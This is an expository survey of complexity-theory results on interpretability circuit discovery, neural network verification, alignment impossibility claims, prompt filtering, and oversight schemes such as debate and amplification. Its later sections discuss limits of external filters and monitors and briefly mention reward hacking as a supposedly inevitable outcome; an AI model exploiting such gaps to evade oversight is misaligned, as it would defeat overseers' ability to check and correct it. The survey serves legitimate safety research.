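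In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out the complexity of many questions about circuits. They used the definition of the network from Barceló and colleagues and the distinction between local and global from Bassan's group. A circuit is locally faithful if it gives the same output as the network on inputs the researcher supplies, and globally faithful if it does so on all possible inputs.

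The table gives their main results. Unless it says otherwise, the researcher also sets a maximum number of units.

| What the researcher wants | Definition | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Gives the network's output on its own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimal sufficient circuit | Sufficient, and contains no smaller sufficient circuit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
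| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, of any size | Sufficient, and comes with one unit whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time | Open |
| Number of sufficient circuits | A count of them | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Necessary circuit | Shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ablation | Units whose removal changes the network's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
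| Patching | Units that switch the network to another input's output when they receive their activity from that input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k units from a chosen set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Gnostic neurons | Units that respond strongly to every input in one collection and weakly to every input in another | Polynomial time | Open |

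The table includes two new classes, #P and coNP. Problems in #P involve counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. coNP is like NP, except that the "no" answers have short certificates. For example, one set of k units whose removal changes the output proves that the output is not robust.

The questions differ in what a researcher could do with the answer. A sufficient circuit works in isolation, so it gives a shorter description of how the network produces a behaviour. Ablation concerns units within the rest of the network. Critics object that setting a unit to zero is arbitrary, because the unit might never output zero in normal use. Patching avoids this by copying in activity that the network produced on another input. A necessary circuit is among the hardest to find, but it would be the most useful for disabling a behaviour, since every sufficient circuit for that behaviour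 includes at least part of it.

The counting results show that it is also hard to find out how many sufficient circuits there are. A researcher would like to know this before starting, because a crude search would probably find one if there were many.

Gnostic neurons are easy to find because the researcher only has to run the network on each listed input and note which units respond. The problem stays easy if the researcher also requires that silencing a unit changes the behaviour. So a team with a set of prompts that draw false answers and a set that draw honest ones can quickly find single units that separate the two, if any exist.

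### Why small sufficient circuits are hard to find

The hardness proof for a single input is a reduction from Clique, the search for k mutual friends. It turns a list of friendships into a network with four layers:

1. One input unit, which sends out a 1.
2. One unit for each person, which passes the 1 on.
3. One unit for each friendship, which receives a connection from both friends. Its bias is −1, so it outputs 1 if both friends' units are there and 0 if either is missing.
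4. One output unit, with a bias that lets it answer 1 only if at least k(k−1)/2 friendship units are active. That is the number of pairs among k people.

The whole network outputs 1 if the list has at least k(k−1)/2 friendships. If it has fewer, no group of k mutual friends can exist, so no search is needed. The question is whether some circuit of at most k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 units also outputs 1.

If k mutual friends exist, their units and the units for the friendships among them form such a circuit, together with the input and output units. Conversely, any circuit that outputs 1 must contain k(k−1)/2 active friendship units as well as the input and output units, so the size limit leaves room for at most k people. Since k people form only k(k−1)/2 pairs, every pair must be friends. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly. For the 300 mutual friends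 in Fortnow's Facebook example, the circuit would have 44,850 + 300 + 2 = 45,152 units.

The same construction shows that several restrictions don't make the search easier. The network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, however many people are on the list. The circuit's size, its width and the largest bias depend only on k. Since Clique is W[1]-hard when k is the parameter, Adolfi and colleagues conclude that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when all these quantities are small together. Building shallow networks therefore does not avoid the problem. Shallow networks may still be easier to interpret than deep ones, as Barceló and colleagues' earlier work suggested when it found that some questions about decisions get harder with depth. Adolfi and colleagues also looked at five kinds of approximate solution and proved that, for most of the hard search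 problems, none can be found in polynomial time.

For global faithfulness, the reduction starts from a different problem. Given an always-true formula made of terms joined by "or", the problem is to decide whether some k of the terms are enough to make it always true. The reduction builds a network with units for each term, in which a small enough circuit matches the network on every input exactly when the circuit's terms are enough. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult here, which is why the global question is higher in the polynomial hierarchy than the local one.

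Like the earlier hardness results, these theorems concern the worst case. Their proofs use untrained networks whose weights a theorist chose to encode a puzzle.

### An example with 60 units

Suppose a researcher wants the smallest circuit in a 60-unit network that reproduces the network's output on one input. The network has 2⁶⁰ subsets of units, and checking all of them at a billion a second would take more than 36 years.

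The researcher could try the smallest subsets first. If the smallest sufficient circuit has eight units, this takes about three seconds, because 60 units have about three billion subsets of eight or fewer. But the number of subsets grows quickly with the size of the network. In a network of 6,000 units, trying every set of eight would take more than a billion years. W[1]-hardness means that no method is likely to avoid this growth in general, even when the circuit is that small.

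Now suppose the researcher settles for a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one unit whose removal is known to break it. They switch off the units one at a time in a fixed order, leave each one off, and run the network again after each step. The behaviour must break by the time all 60 are off, so this takes at most 60 checks. If it breaks when the 23rd unit goes off, the researcher switches that unit back on and has a quasi-minimal circuit of 38 units.

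The algorithm that Adolfi and colleagues describe is even faster. It tests the circuit with half the units off, then keeps halving the remaining range until it finds a point where the behaviour persists but turning off one more unit stops it. For 60 units this takes six checks. The researcher can choose the order in which to turn units off, and starting with those that seem to matter least tends to give smaller circuits.

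The researcher has learned that 38 units are enough and that one of them is a breaking point, but nothing about the other 37, most of which could be superfluous. The smallest circuit in the network might have eight units and include some of the 22 that the researcher threw away. The breaking point is indispensable only to this circuit. Removing it from the full network, with those 22 units switched back on, may change nothing, because other units can produce the same behaviour. Someone who hoped to delete a behaviour by deleting the breaking point would have to test that separately, though testing a single unit on a given input takes only one more run.

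*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the steps between a quasi-minimal circuit and the smallest one. It uses a toy network with two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units. Unit 1 copies x₂. Units 2 and 3 both copy x₁. Units 4 and 5 both output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and unit 6 always outputs 0. The network answers 1 if an odd number of its units output 1. Units 2 and 3 cancel out, as do units 4 and 5, so the answer is always x₂.

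| Grade of minimality | What breaks the circuit | Example | Checks for n units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one particular unit | Units 1 to 5 | About log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit | Units 1, 2 and 3 | At most about n²/2 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of units | Units 2 and 4 | n, if adding units never breaks a circuit |
| Cardinally minimal | The same, and no sufficient circuit in the network is smaller | Unit 1 | Up to 2ⁿ by plain search |

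Testing a circuit one unit at a time can be misleading, as the locally minimal circuit shows. Removing unit 1, 2 or 3 on its own breaks the circuit, so each looks essential. But units 2 and 3 cancel each other, so removing both leaves a working circuit made up of unit 1 alone.

The subset-minimal row depends on monotonicity, which means that adding units to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. Many circuits fail this condition, since an added unit with a negative weight can push the output in the opposite direction. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a stricter test of faithfulness that guarantees monotonicity under some technical conditions. The circuit must match the network throughout a region of inputs, and must still give the right answers when the missing units are set to any values they could take over a region at least as large. The researcher then needs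 only n checks, but each one requires proving a statement about infinitely many inputs, which is itself a hard problem.

The question in the second row of the main table has a limit on circuit size. Adolfi and colleagues list as open whether a researcher can find a minimal sufficient circuit of *any* size in polynomial time. Their results rule out a fast general method for finding small circuits, but one may still exist for finding circuits with no superfluous parts.

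### Circuits that match only where someone tested them

Interpretability researchers sometimes find a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour on their test data, then discover that the two differ on other inputs. They call this an interpretability illusion. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between the local and global questions partly explains it. The local question is in NP, so researchers can translate it into SAT and use solvers that have been improved over decades. The global question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and theorists do not expect it to have an efficient translation into SAT.

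Adolfi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a widely used method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. The method goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those whose loss changes the behaviour only slightly. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems that Adolfi's team proved hard. They suggest that it still often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which resemble minimal ones in some respects. This would also explain why its circuits tend to contain superfluous parts and why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

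The argument has the same form as the one against intractable theories of the mind. Circuit-finding programs finish running, so the circuits they return are probably not, in general, the smallest faithful ones.

The complexity gap explains less about the illusions than it might seem to, though. A circuit chosen because it matches a network on 500 prompts may fail on the 501st just because nobody tested it there, and this would still be true if P = NP. The gap does give a reason why researchers can't simply switch to the stricter question and expect to answer it for every network.

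Experiments in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* help separate these two explanations. They built circuits by removing components from small image-recognition networks one at a time, as Conmy's method does. One version allowed a removal if the circuit still agreed with the network on sampled images. The other required a verification program to prove that the two agreed, within a set tolerance, on every input in a small region around those images. The circuits from sampling agreed throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 100% for the verified ones. The verified circuits were only slightly larger. On images of handwritten digits, they averaged about 16 units instead of 13.

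So good circuits did exist in those networks, and a simple search found them once the test was strict enough. The earlier illusions came from weak testing. But the complexity of the problem made the strict search slow. On a standard set of photographs, the running time rose from about a quarter of a second to about 50 minutes per circuit. The networks were also small, and the test covered only small regions, far short of all possible inputs.

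Global questions also aren't always harder than local ones. Bassan and colleagues studied explanations that only have to hold with a certain probability. Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants who have defaulted before and have no guarantor, and approves everyone else. Half of all applicants have defaulted and, independently, half have a guarantor. The model approves one applicant who has both a past default and a guarantor. A random applicant has a 75% chance of approval, but a random applicant who has defaulted has only a 50% chance. Adding the past default to the explanation of this applicant's approval therefore makes the explanation worse, and then adding the guarantor raises the chance to 100%. Because scores can fall and rise like this, a search that adds or removes one feature at a time can get stuck.

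Averaged over all applicants, the score never falls when a feature is added. Two random applicants get the same decision 62.5% of the time, which rises to 75% if they must match on past defaults and 100% if they must match on both features. Bassan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As a result, when the average is over a fixed dataset, a global explanation with no superfluous features can be computed in polynomial time, even for neural networks, while computing the local version is NP-hard.

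This result concerns input features, so it doesn't contradict the results about circuits. But Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that the local question is easier than the global one for other circuit problems too, and the bank example suggests that the difficulty of the global question depends heavily on what "global" means. An average over a dataset is much easier to work with than a guarantee for every input, partly because an average can hide rare failures.

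### Transformers and current practice

Today's large language models are transformers, which alternate multilayer perceptrons with attention layers that move information between words. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results bear on the search for circuits of individual units in transformers, because a method that works on every transformer must also work on those whose attention layers contribute nothing, and these are little more than stacks of perceptrons. No one appears to have published a separate hardness proof for transformer circuits.

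Researchers often simplify the search by treating a whole attention head or perceptron block as one unit, but this usually still leaves too many subsets to try. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 perceptron blocks, so it has about 10⁴⁷ possible circuits.

For the largest models, researchers mostly train a replacement for parts of the network and trace circuits through that instead of the original. In the replacement, only a few features are active at a time, and each has a readable label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether a sentence keeps the same labels when its wording changes. They compared the 20 most active features before and after, measuring overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of different features across both lists. Swapping one word for a synonym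 reduced the overlap to between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model and the type of trained replacement. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell as low as 0.05. In one case, the leading features of a request about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture.

Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself. Its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word swaps, so a perfectly faithful replacement would have changed its prediction in those cases too. The experiment still shows that an explanation that is correct for one sentence may not hold for a close paraphrase. This is another instance of the local/global problem, although the hardness proofs do not directly cover this setting.

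According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods also have trouble with behaviour that unfolds over a longer text. They usually identify the computation behind one particular token, a word or piece of a word. The survey adds that it is hard for researchers to tell whether a computation they have found is sufficient for a behaviour (a "sufficient circuit" in the main table) or is one of several that produce it together.

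*MechRL* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed to find circuits by learning how to search for them. Its program learns by trial and error to remove connections from a network while preserving a behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, it found faithful circuits for new ones without a fresh search for each. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the program only has to exploit regularities in the networks it is given. A fair estimate of the computation includes the training, as with the heuristics that evolution supposedly supplied.

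Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze" efforts to interpret neural networks. They recommend looking for quantities that are small in real networks and designing new questions that are both tractable and useful, such as the search for quasi-minimal circuits. They accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes even the ideal questions easy, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Their results count most heavily against proposals that promise the smallest circuit, or one that is faithful on every input, for any network a developer might build.

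## The case against guaranteed oversight: verification, filtering and agreement on values

Several researchers argue that complexity theory rules out guarantees about what a network does, as well as explanations of how it works. On the strongest version of their view, the obstacles are mathematical, so better engineering will never let anyone prove a highly capable AI system safe, build a filter that reliably stops its harmful uses, or bring it into agreement with people on everything they value.

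Most of the theorems behind this view establish that no efficient method works on *every* model. A developer who is about to release a model needs to know whether any method works on that particular model, and these theorems do not rule that out.

### Verifying a neural network

The best-known hardness result comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presents a program that proves facts about neural networks. The networks consist mainly of ReLUs, units like those in the circuit proofs, which output zero instead of a negative total. The verification problem is to decide, given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether any input that meets the input constraints produces an output that meets the output constraints.

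One of their test cases was a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made up of 45 networks. Each network takes in the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system picks the one with the lowest score. One rule is that the system must not pick "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards this one. To check the rule, an engineer writes constraints that describe a violation: the inputs match that situation, and no advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict".

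A certificate of violation is a single input that fits this description, here five numbers. Anyone can check it by running the network once. If no such input exists, the network obeys the rule, but no known form of short certificate can prove this for every network. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard), so confirming that none exists is coNP-complete.

Katz and colleagues proved hardness by a reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes a small piece of network that computes

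1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The output unit adds up the results for all n clauses, and the output constraint requires a total of n. An input that meets the constraints is then an assignment that satisfies the formula.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in this proof. The first was that the certificate is a violating input, which consists of real numbers, and nobody had shown that such an input could always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that the network becomes linear once you specify which ReLUs are active, so a standard theorem about linear constraints guarantees a short enough solution. The second was that the reduction needs inputs close to 0 or 1, but the original device for enforcing this also let through an input of 0.5.

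They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights and biases take only three values. It is tractable when the number of ReLUs is small. With k ReLUs there are 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive units, and a verifier can check each one in polynomial time, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k.

The aircraft networks had 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues, whose paper introduced the hardness result, nevertheless proved several safety properties of these networks, because their program could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. The program ran out of time on some of the other aircraft tests. Assuming P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out a verifier that is fast for every network and every rule, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular networks.

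### Verifying programs and agents

A network of this kind always finishes after a fixed number of steps. An AI agent that writes and runs programs may not, and this can make verification undecidable instead of just slow. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs' functions or for none.

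In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that nobody can currently certify as safe. The program checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is therefore safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Tests of a million steps find nothing wrong with it.

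Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who decides whether to let a program run based on its code, and who accepts only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows whether such evidence exists for *every* program that breaks a rule, and for *every* program that follows it.

| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
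| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The gatekeeper can catch a forbidden action by running the program until the action occurs, but it cannot confirm that the action will never occur, however long it watches. With the other two rules, it cannot confirm even a violation this way, because a program that has stopped responding looks the same as one that is taking a long time.

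If a rule covers only a program's first T steps, the gatekeeper can settle every case by running the program for T steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that always answers correctly must take nearly T steps on at least one program. A checker that may decline to answer can be faster. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases came from deliberate constructions and were not typical.

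Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. AGI means AI with abilities as general as a person's, and Gumbau Mezquita assumes that such a system can carry out any computation. The main theorem is that no algorithm for certifying the safety of such systems can be infallible (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and tractable (running in a reasonable time) all at once.

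This claim covers all models, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that such results leave room for provably aligned systems. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but point out that developers choose which systems to build. Developers could combine components already proved safe, using operations that preserve safety, and ensure that the system always halts. For a network with L bits of input, a verifier could then in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, though this would usually take far too long.

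An easier option is to run a second program, a judge, on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, so nobody has to verify the network. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that one fixed, finite system can be verifiable, but objects that an AGI would keep modifying itself. A certificate for one version would not cover the next, and no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next modification will preserve safety. A developer could instead allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety. This gives up completeness, since the developer would reject some safe improvements, but they would never approve an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as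 sacrifices of generality. The size of this sacrifice depends on how many useful modifications have proofs that someone can find, which the theorem does not determine.

### Agreeing on what people value

A verifier needs a rule to check, and for a general-purpose AI system the rule would have to reflect what people want. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) analyses how much humans and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on what people want. The analysis uses communication complexity, which counts the bits the parties exchange rather than the steps they compute. Its main lower bound therefore does not depend on P ≠ NP and applies even to agents with unlimited computing power.

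The model has these parts:

- There are N agents, some human and some AI.
- There are M tasks. Each task j has a finite number of possible states, Dⱼ, and an objective fⱼ that gives every state a score from 0 to 1.
- Each agent starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the states, and with partial information about which state is the actual one. Different agents may have different priors.
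- The agents send one another messages, such as their current estimate of the score. After each message they rule out the states in which the sender would have sent something else.

Alignment in this model means approximate agreement. For every task j and every pair of agents i and k, the final estimates must satisfy

Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ ) > 1 − δⱼ,

where Eᵢ[fⱼ] is the score that agent i expects, given its own prior and everything it has learned. The tolerance εⱼ is how far apart two estimates may be, and δⱼ limits the probability that they are further apart than that.

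*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, introduces the model with an example in which a human, Alice, and a robot, Rob, consider whether Rob should carry a vase across a room. The vase is either cheap or antique, and the floor is either dry or wet. Carrying a cheap vase scores 1 on a dry floor and 0.6 on a wet one, while carrying an antique scores 0.4 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one. Both initially treat the four states as equally likely. Alice then sees that the vase is antique, so she expects a score of 0.2. Rob detects that the floor is wet, so he expects 0.3.

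With a tolerance of 0.05, they do not yet agree. Alice sends her estimate of 0.2. She would have sent 0.8 if the vase were cheap, so Rob infers that it is antique and lowers its own estimate to 0. Rob sends this new estimate, and Alice infers from it that the floor is wet. After two messages, both expect 0.

The published lower bound is that there exist objectives, state spaces and priors for which any method of communicating needs

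Ω(M·N²·log(1/ε)) bits.

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times", and ε is the smallest of the tolerances. For 10 agents, 1,000 tasks and a tolerance of 0.01, the expression equals about 660,000 bits, ignoring the constant. A typical photograph takes more data than that. The bound becomes impractically large only when the number of tasks or agents is enormous.

Nayebi argues that covering "all human values" would make M, the number of objectives, enormous. If people have a separate objective for each of exponentially many situations, M is exponential, and so is the communication needed to reach agreement. No amount of intelligence or goodwill on either side would reduce the communication required. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable.

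The conclusion depends on whether values really consist of exponentially many objectives that have to be settled separately. Someone who wants nobody to get hurt has one objective that applies to a vast number of states. A large D does not by itself make M large, and D does not appear in the general bound at all. It does appear in a stronger bound for a narrower class of methods, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first construct a shared prior in a particular way. These methods need

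Ω(M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε))) bits

in the worst case, where ν measures how far apart the priors are and D is the size of the smallest state space. Under those conditions, even a single objective can be expensive to agree on.

The factor N² comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree, including every pair of humans. If N were the world's population, people would have to settle their disagreements with each other as well as with the AI. In this model, an AI system would not count as aligned if the people it served still disagreed.

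Nayebi also proves that agreement is always achievable. Agents with unlimited computing power need at most on the order of M·N²·D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is now the size of the largest state space. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's method may take time exponential in D. If these agents must also be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners, the formula for this time gives a number with about 19 trillion digits, even for two agents with a shared prior, one task and very loose tolerances. This is an upper bound on the running time of one method, so it does not show that every method would be slow.

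Methods in which agents learn about each other by sampling face a lower bound. If two agents' priors differ by ν, such a method may need about 1/ν samples to account for the difference, so a one-in-a-million difference could take a million samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure of success without doing what its designers wanted, is "globally inevitable". The bound supports only the weaker claim that sampling can miss rare states. Whether a system will exploit those states depends on what it learned to do in training.

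Nayebi sees the results as reason for cautious optimism and suggests several ways around them. People could agree on a small set of values rather than all of them, and a follow-up paper proposes such a set for corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to accept correction). They could also delegate some objectives or specify them gradually, as needed. Overseers could focus on the states where mistakes would be dangerous and use communication methods that exploit the structure of the task. It may also be enough to agree on which action is best, without agreeing on its expected score. The lower bound doesn't rule out these approaches because it applies to the worst-case objectives and priors, whereas Alice and Rob needed only two messages.

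### Filtering prompts

A company might accept that a model is not fully aligned and put a filter in front of it to block dangerous requests. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, assuming time-lock puzzles exist, for some language models no filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. A time-lock puzzle is a message that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation.

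They acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. But they conclude in general that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, when the proof shows this only for some models. The theorem does not establish that any model now in use lacks a good filter, but it gives a regulator who cannot look inside a model a reason not to assume that one exists.

### An argument that overreaches

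*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) tries to derive impossibility from computational hardness. One of the paper's five "pillars of impossibility" is that it is coNP-complete to confirm that a policy (a rule that gives an output for each input) is safe on every input. This resembles the result on network verification. Other pillars concern how rare safe policies are, and these have more serious problems.

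One of the theorems is based on counting policies. With m yes/no inputs there are 2ᵐ possible situations, so there are 2^(2ᵐ) policies that answer yes or no in each. Yao assumes that only one of them is safe. For m = 4 the safe share is 1 in 65,536, and it shrinks extremely fast as m grows.

The result depends mostly on the assumption. Suppose the wrong answer is dangerous in only s of the m situations and either answer is acceptable in the rest. Then 1 in 2ˢ policies is safe. If s = 1, half of all policies are safe, however large m is.

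Even a tiny share would not be evidence about which policies training finds, because training does not sample policies at random. For example, the policy that outputs "yes" when more than half of its ten inputs are "yes" is one of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, yet a single perceptron can learn it from examples. Policies that recognise handwritten digits are also rare among the possible ones, and training finds them too.

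Yao also argues that safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, as a line has zero area on a sheet of paper. The proof relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe networks having zero volume, but a safe network does not have to be on that boundary. For example, a network might refuse a request whenever its final output is negative, and output −1 for every input in some bounded range. A slight change to all its weights leaves the output close to −1, so all nearby networks are safe too, and together they have positive volume. This network is useless, but the same reasoning applies to any useful one that stays safe by a clear margin.

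An experiment in the paper is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Yao randomly generated 50,000 simple linear policies and found that 186 of them, or 0.372%, had a hazard probability below the chosen safety threshold of 1%. This threshold is looser than the theorem's definition of safety, but Yao presents the figure as support for the claim of zero volume. If the policies that met the threshold had zero volume, a random sample would almost certainly contain none of them.

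A further theorem is that a typical training path never meets the safe set, because a curve through a high-dimensional space usually misses a sufficiently thin target. But training paths are not typical curves. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the measured error. On a bowl-shaped surface it approaches the lowest point, even though a single point has zero volume. This doesn't show that training finds safe policies. Whether it does depends on the data, the training objective and the method, which Yao's count leaves out.

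### Whether the results add up

In the position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in general. The paper draws on many such results, including the NP-completeness of network verification, Yao's coNP-completeness result and the filtering theorem. It also cites a 2021 proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can always decide whether a sufficiently powerful program will cause harm.

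In 2026, Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin proved that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. These problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this kind of verification would remain intractable even if P = NP.

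No number of theorems of this type can establish a claim about a particular model, because each shows only that some systems defeat every efficient method, or every method at all. Großmann concedes that restricted systems and some alignment properties may still be easy to verify, and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. "Not solvable" in the paper's title therefore means that general guarantees are unavailable when a complex system operates in an open-ended environment. The paper's other two main claims are that human values do not define a single fixed target, and that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together. Neither claim depends on complexity theory.

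Großmann considers *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues for getting guarantees anyway. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. This is a serious limitation, but even a verifier that gave instant answers would have it, so it is not a matter of computing time.

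Großmann defends relying on worst-case results by arguing that a guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones, since rare failures accumulate when people use a system millions of times. Yao gives the example of a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions, which would mean a catastrophic failure about every 11.6 days.

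This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers every *input* to a model. A developer can insist on that without needing a method that works for every *model*, which is the kind of method the hardness theorems concern. Katz and colleagues' proofs about the aircraft networks cover every input in the stated ranges, however rare, even though their method is not fast on all networks. Following Melo and colleagues' advice to design systems that can be verified is a way to seek the same kind of guarantee for more capable models.

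## The case for choosing oversight schemes by complexity theory

Even when a system can in principle be checked, its developers have to decide who checks it and under what rules. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested comparing oversight schemes by the hardest class of questions a limited overseer could settle with each. It also proposed debate, which does well by this measure.

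In a debate, two AI systems see the same question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and both systems learn through self-play. In their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues replace the human with any polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can settle the questions in P, and a judge that receives a certificate from one untrusted system can settle those in NP. With two optimal debaters and enough turns, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE.

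### How moves in a debate become quantifiers

A judge alone cannot tell whether some small circuit matches a network on all possible inputs, or even confirm that a proposed circuit does. In a two-move debate on this question, one debater, Alice, names a circuit, and the other, Bob, then names an input. The judge runs the circuit and the network on that input, and Alice wins if their outputs match.

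The toy network of six units described earlier always outputs its second input, x₂, and the question is whether a single unit can replace the whole network. If Alice names unit 2, which copies x₁, Bob replies with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The circuit then outputs 1 while the network outputs 0, so Alice loses. If Alice names unit 1, which copies x₂, the circuit matches the network on all four possible inputs, so Bob has no winning reply. Alice therefore has a winning move, which means a single unit can replace the network.

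Write H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after her move x and Bob's reply y. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there exists a move x such that, for all replies y, the judge sides with her. This is the form of the questions in Σ₂ᵖ, and each further move takes the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate covers all of PSPACE.

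The judge sees only one line of play, even when the full argument is enormous. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many there are up to 500. If she gives the true figure of 95, she implies that the upper half contains 74 primes, when it contains 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice must split it again, and after about ten splits she has made a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. For primes up to a 100-digit number, this takes about 330 splits, whereas the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 10⁵⁰ steps.

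The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test one number. Bob has to work out which half contains the lie, and the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to do it.

Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. For debate to work in practice, they write, it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and whether that holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's contents, which made this setting easier than an argument in words.

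### Ranking proposals by their reach

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extended the comparison to other schemes. In that paper, a proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time human has some strategy under which any optimally trained model answers correctly.

| Class | Problems in it | Proposals that reach it |
|---|---|---|
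| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate, recursive reward modelling, amplification |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making |
| NEXP | "Yes" answers have certificates that take at most exponential time to check | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by some algorithm, however slow | Amplification and market making, both with pointers |

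In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistance to judge a model's behaviour. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Cross-examination lets a debater question a separate copy of the opponent, which makes it harder for the opponent to keep a false story consistent.

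The entries are lower bounds, and Hubinger later marked the list as out of date, because amplification without pointers also reaches EXP.

The proof for amplification shows what "reach" means. Suppose some program can solve the problem. The person receives a snapshot of the program's memory, works out one step by hand, and asks the model for the answer from the next snapshot. A model that imitates this perfectly must give the same answer for each snapshot as for the one after it, so its answer for the first snapshot is the program's final answer. The person has to copy out each snapshot, which limits the program to polynomial memory. Pointers remove this limit by letting the person refer to a long text without copying it.

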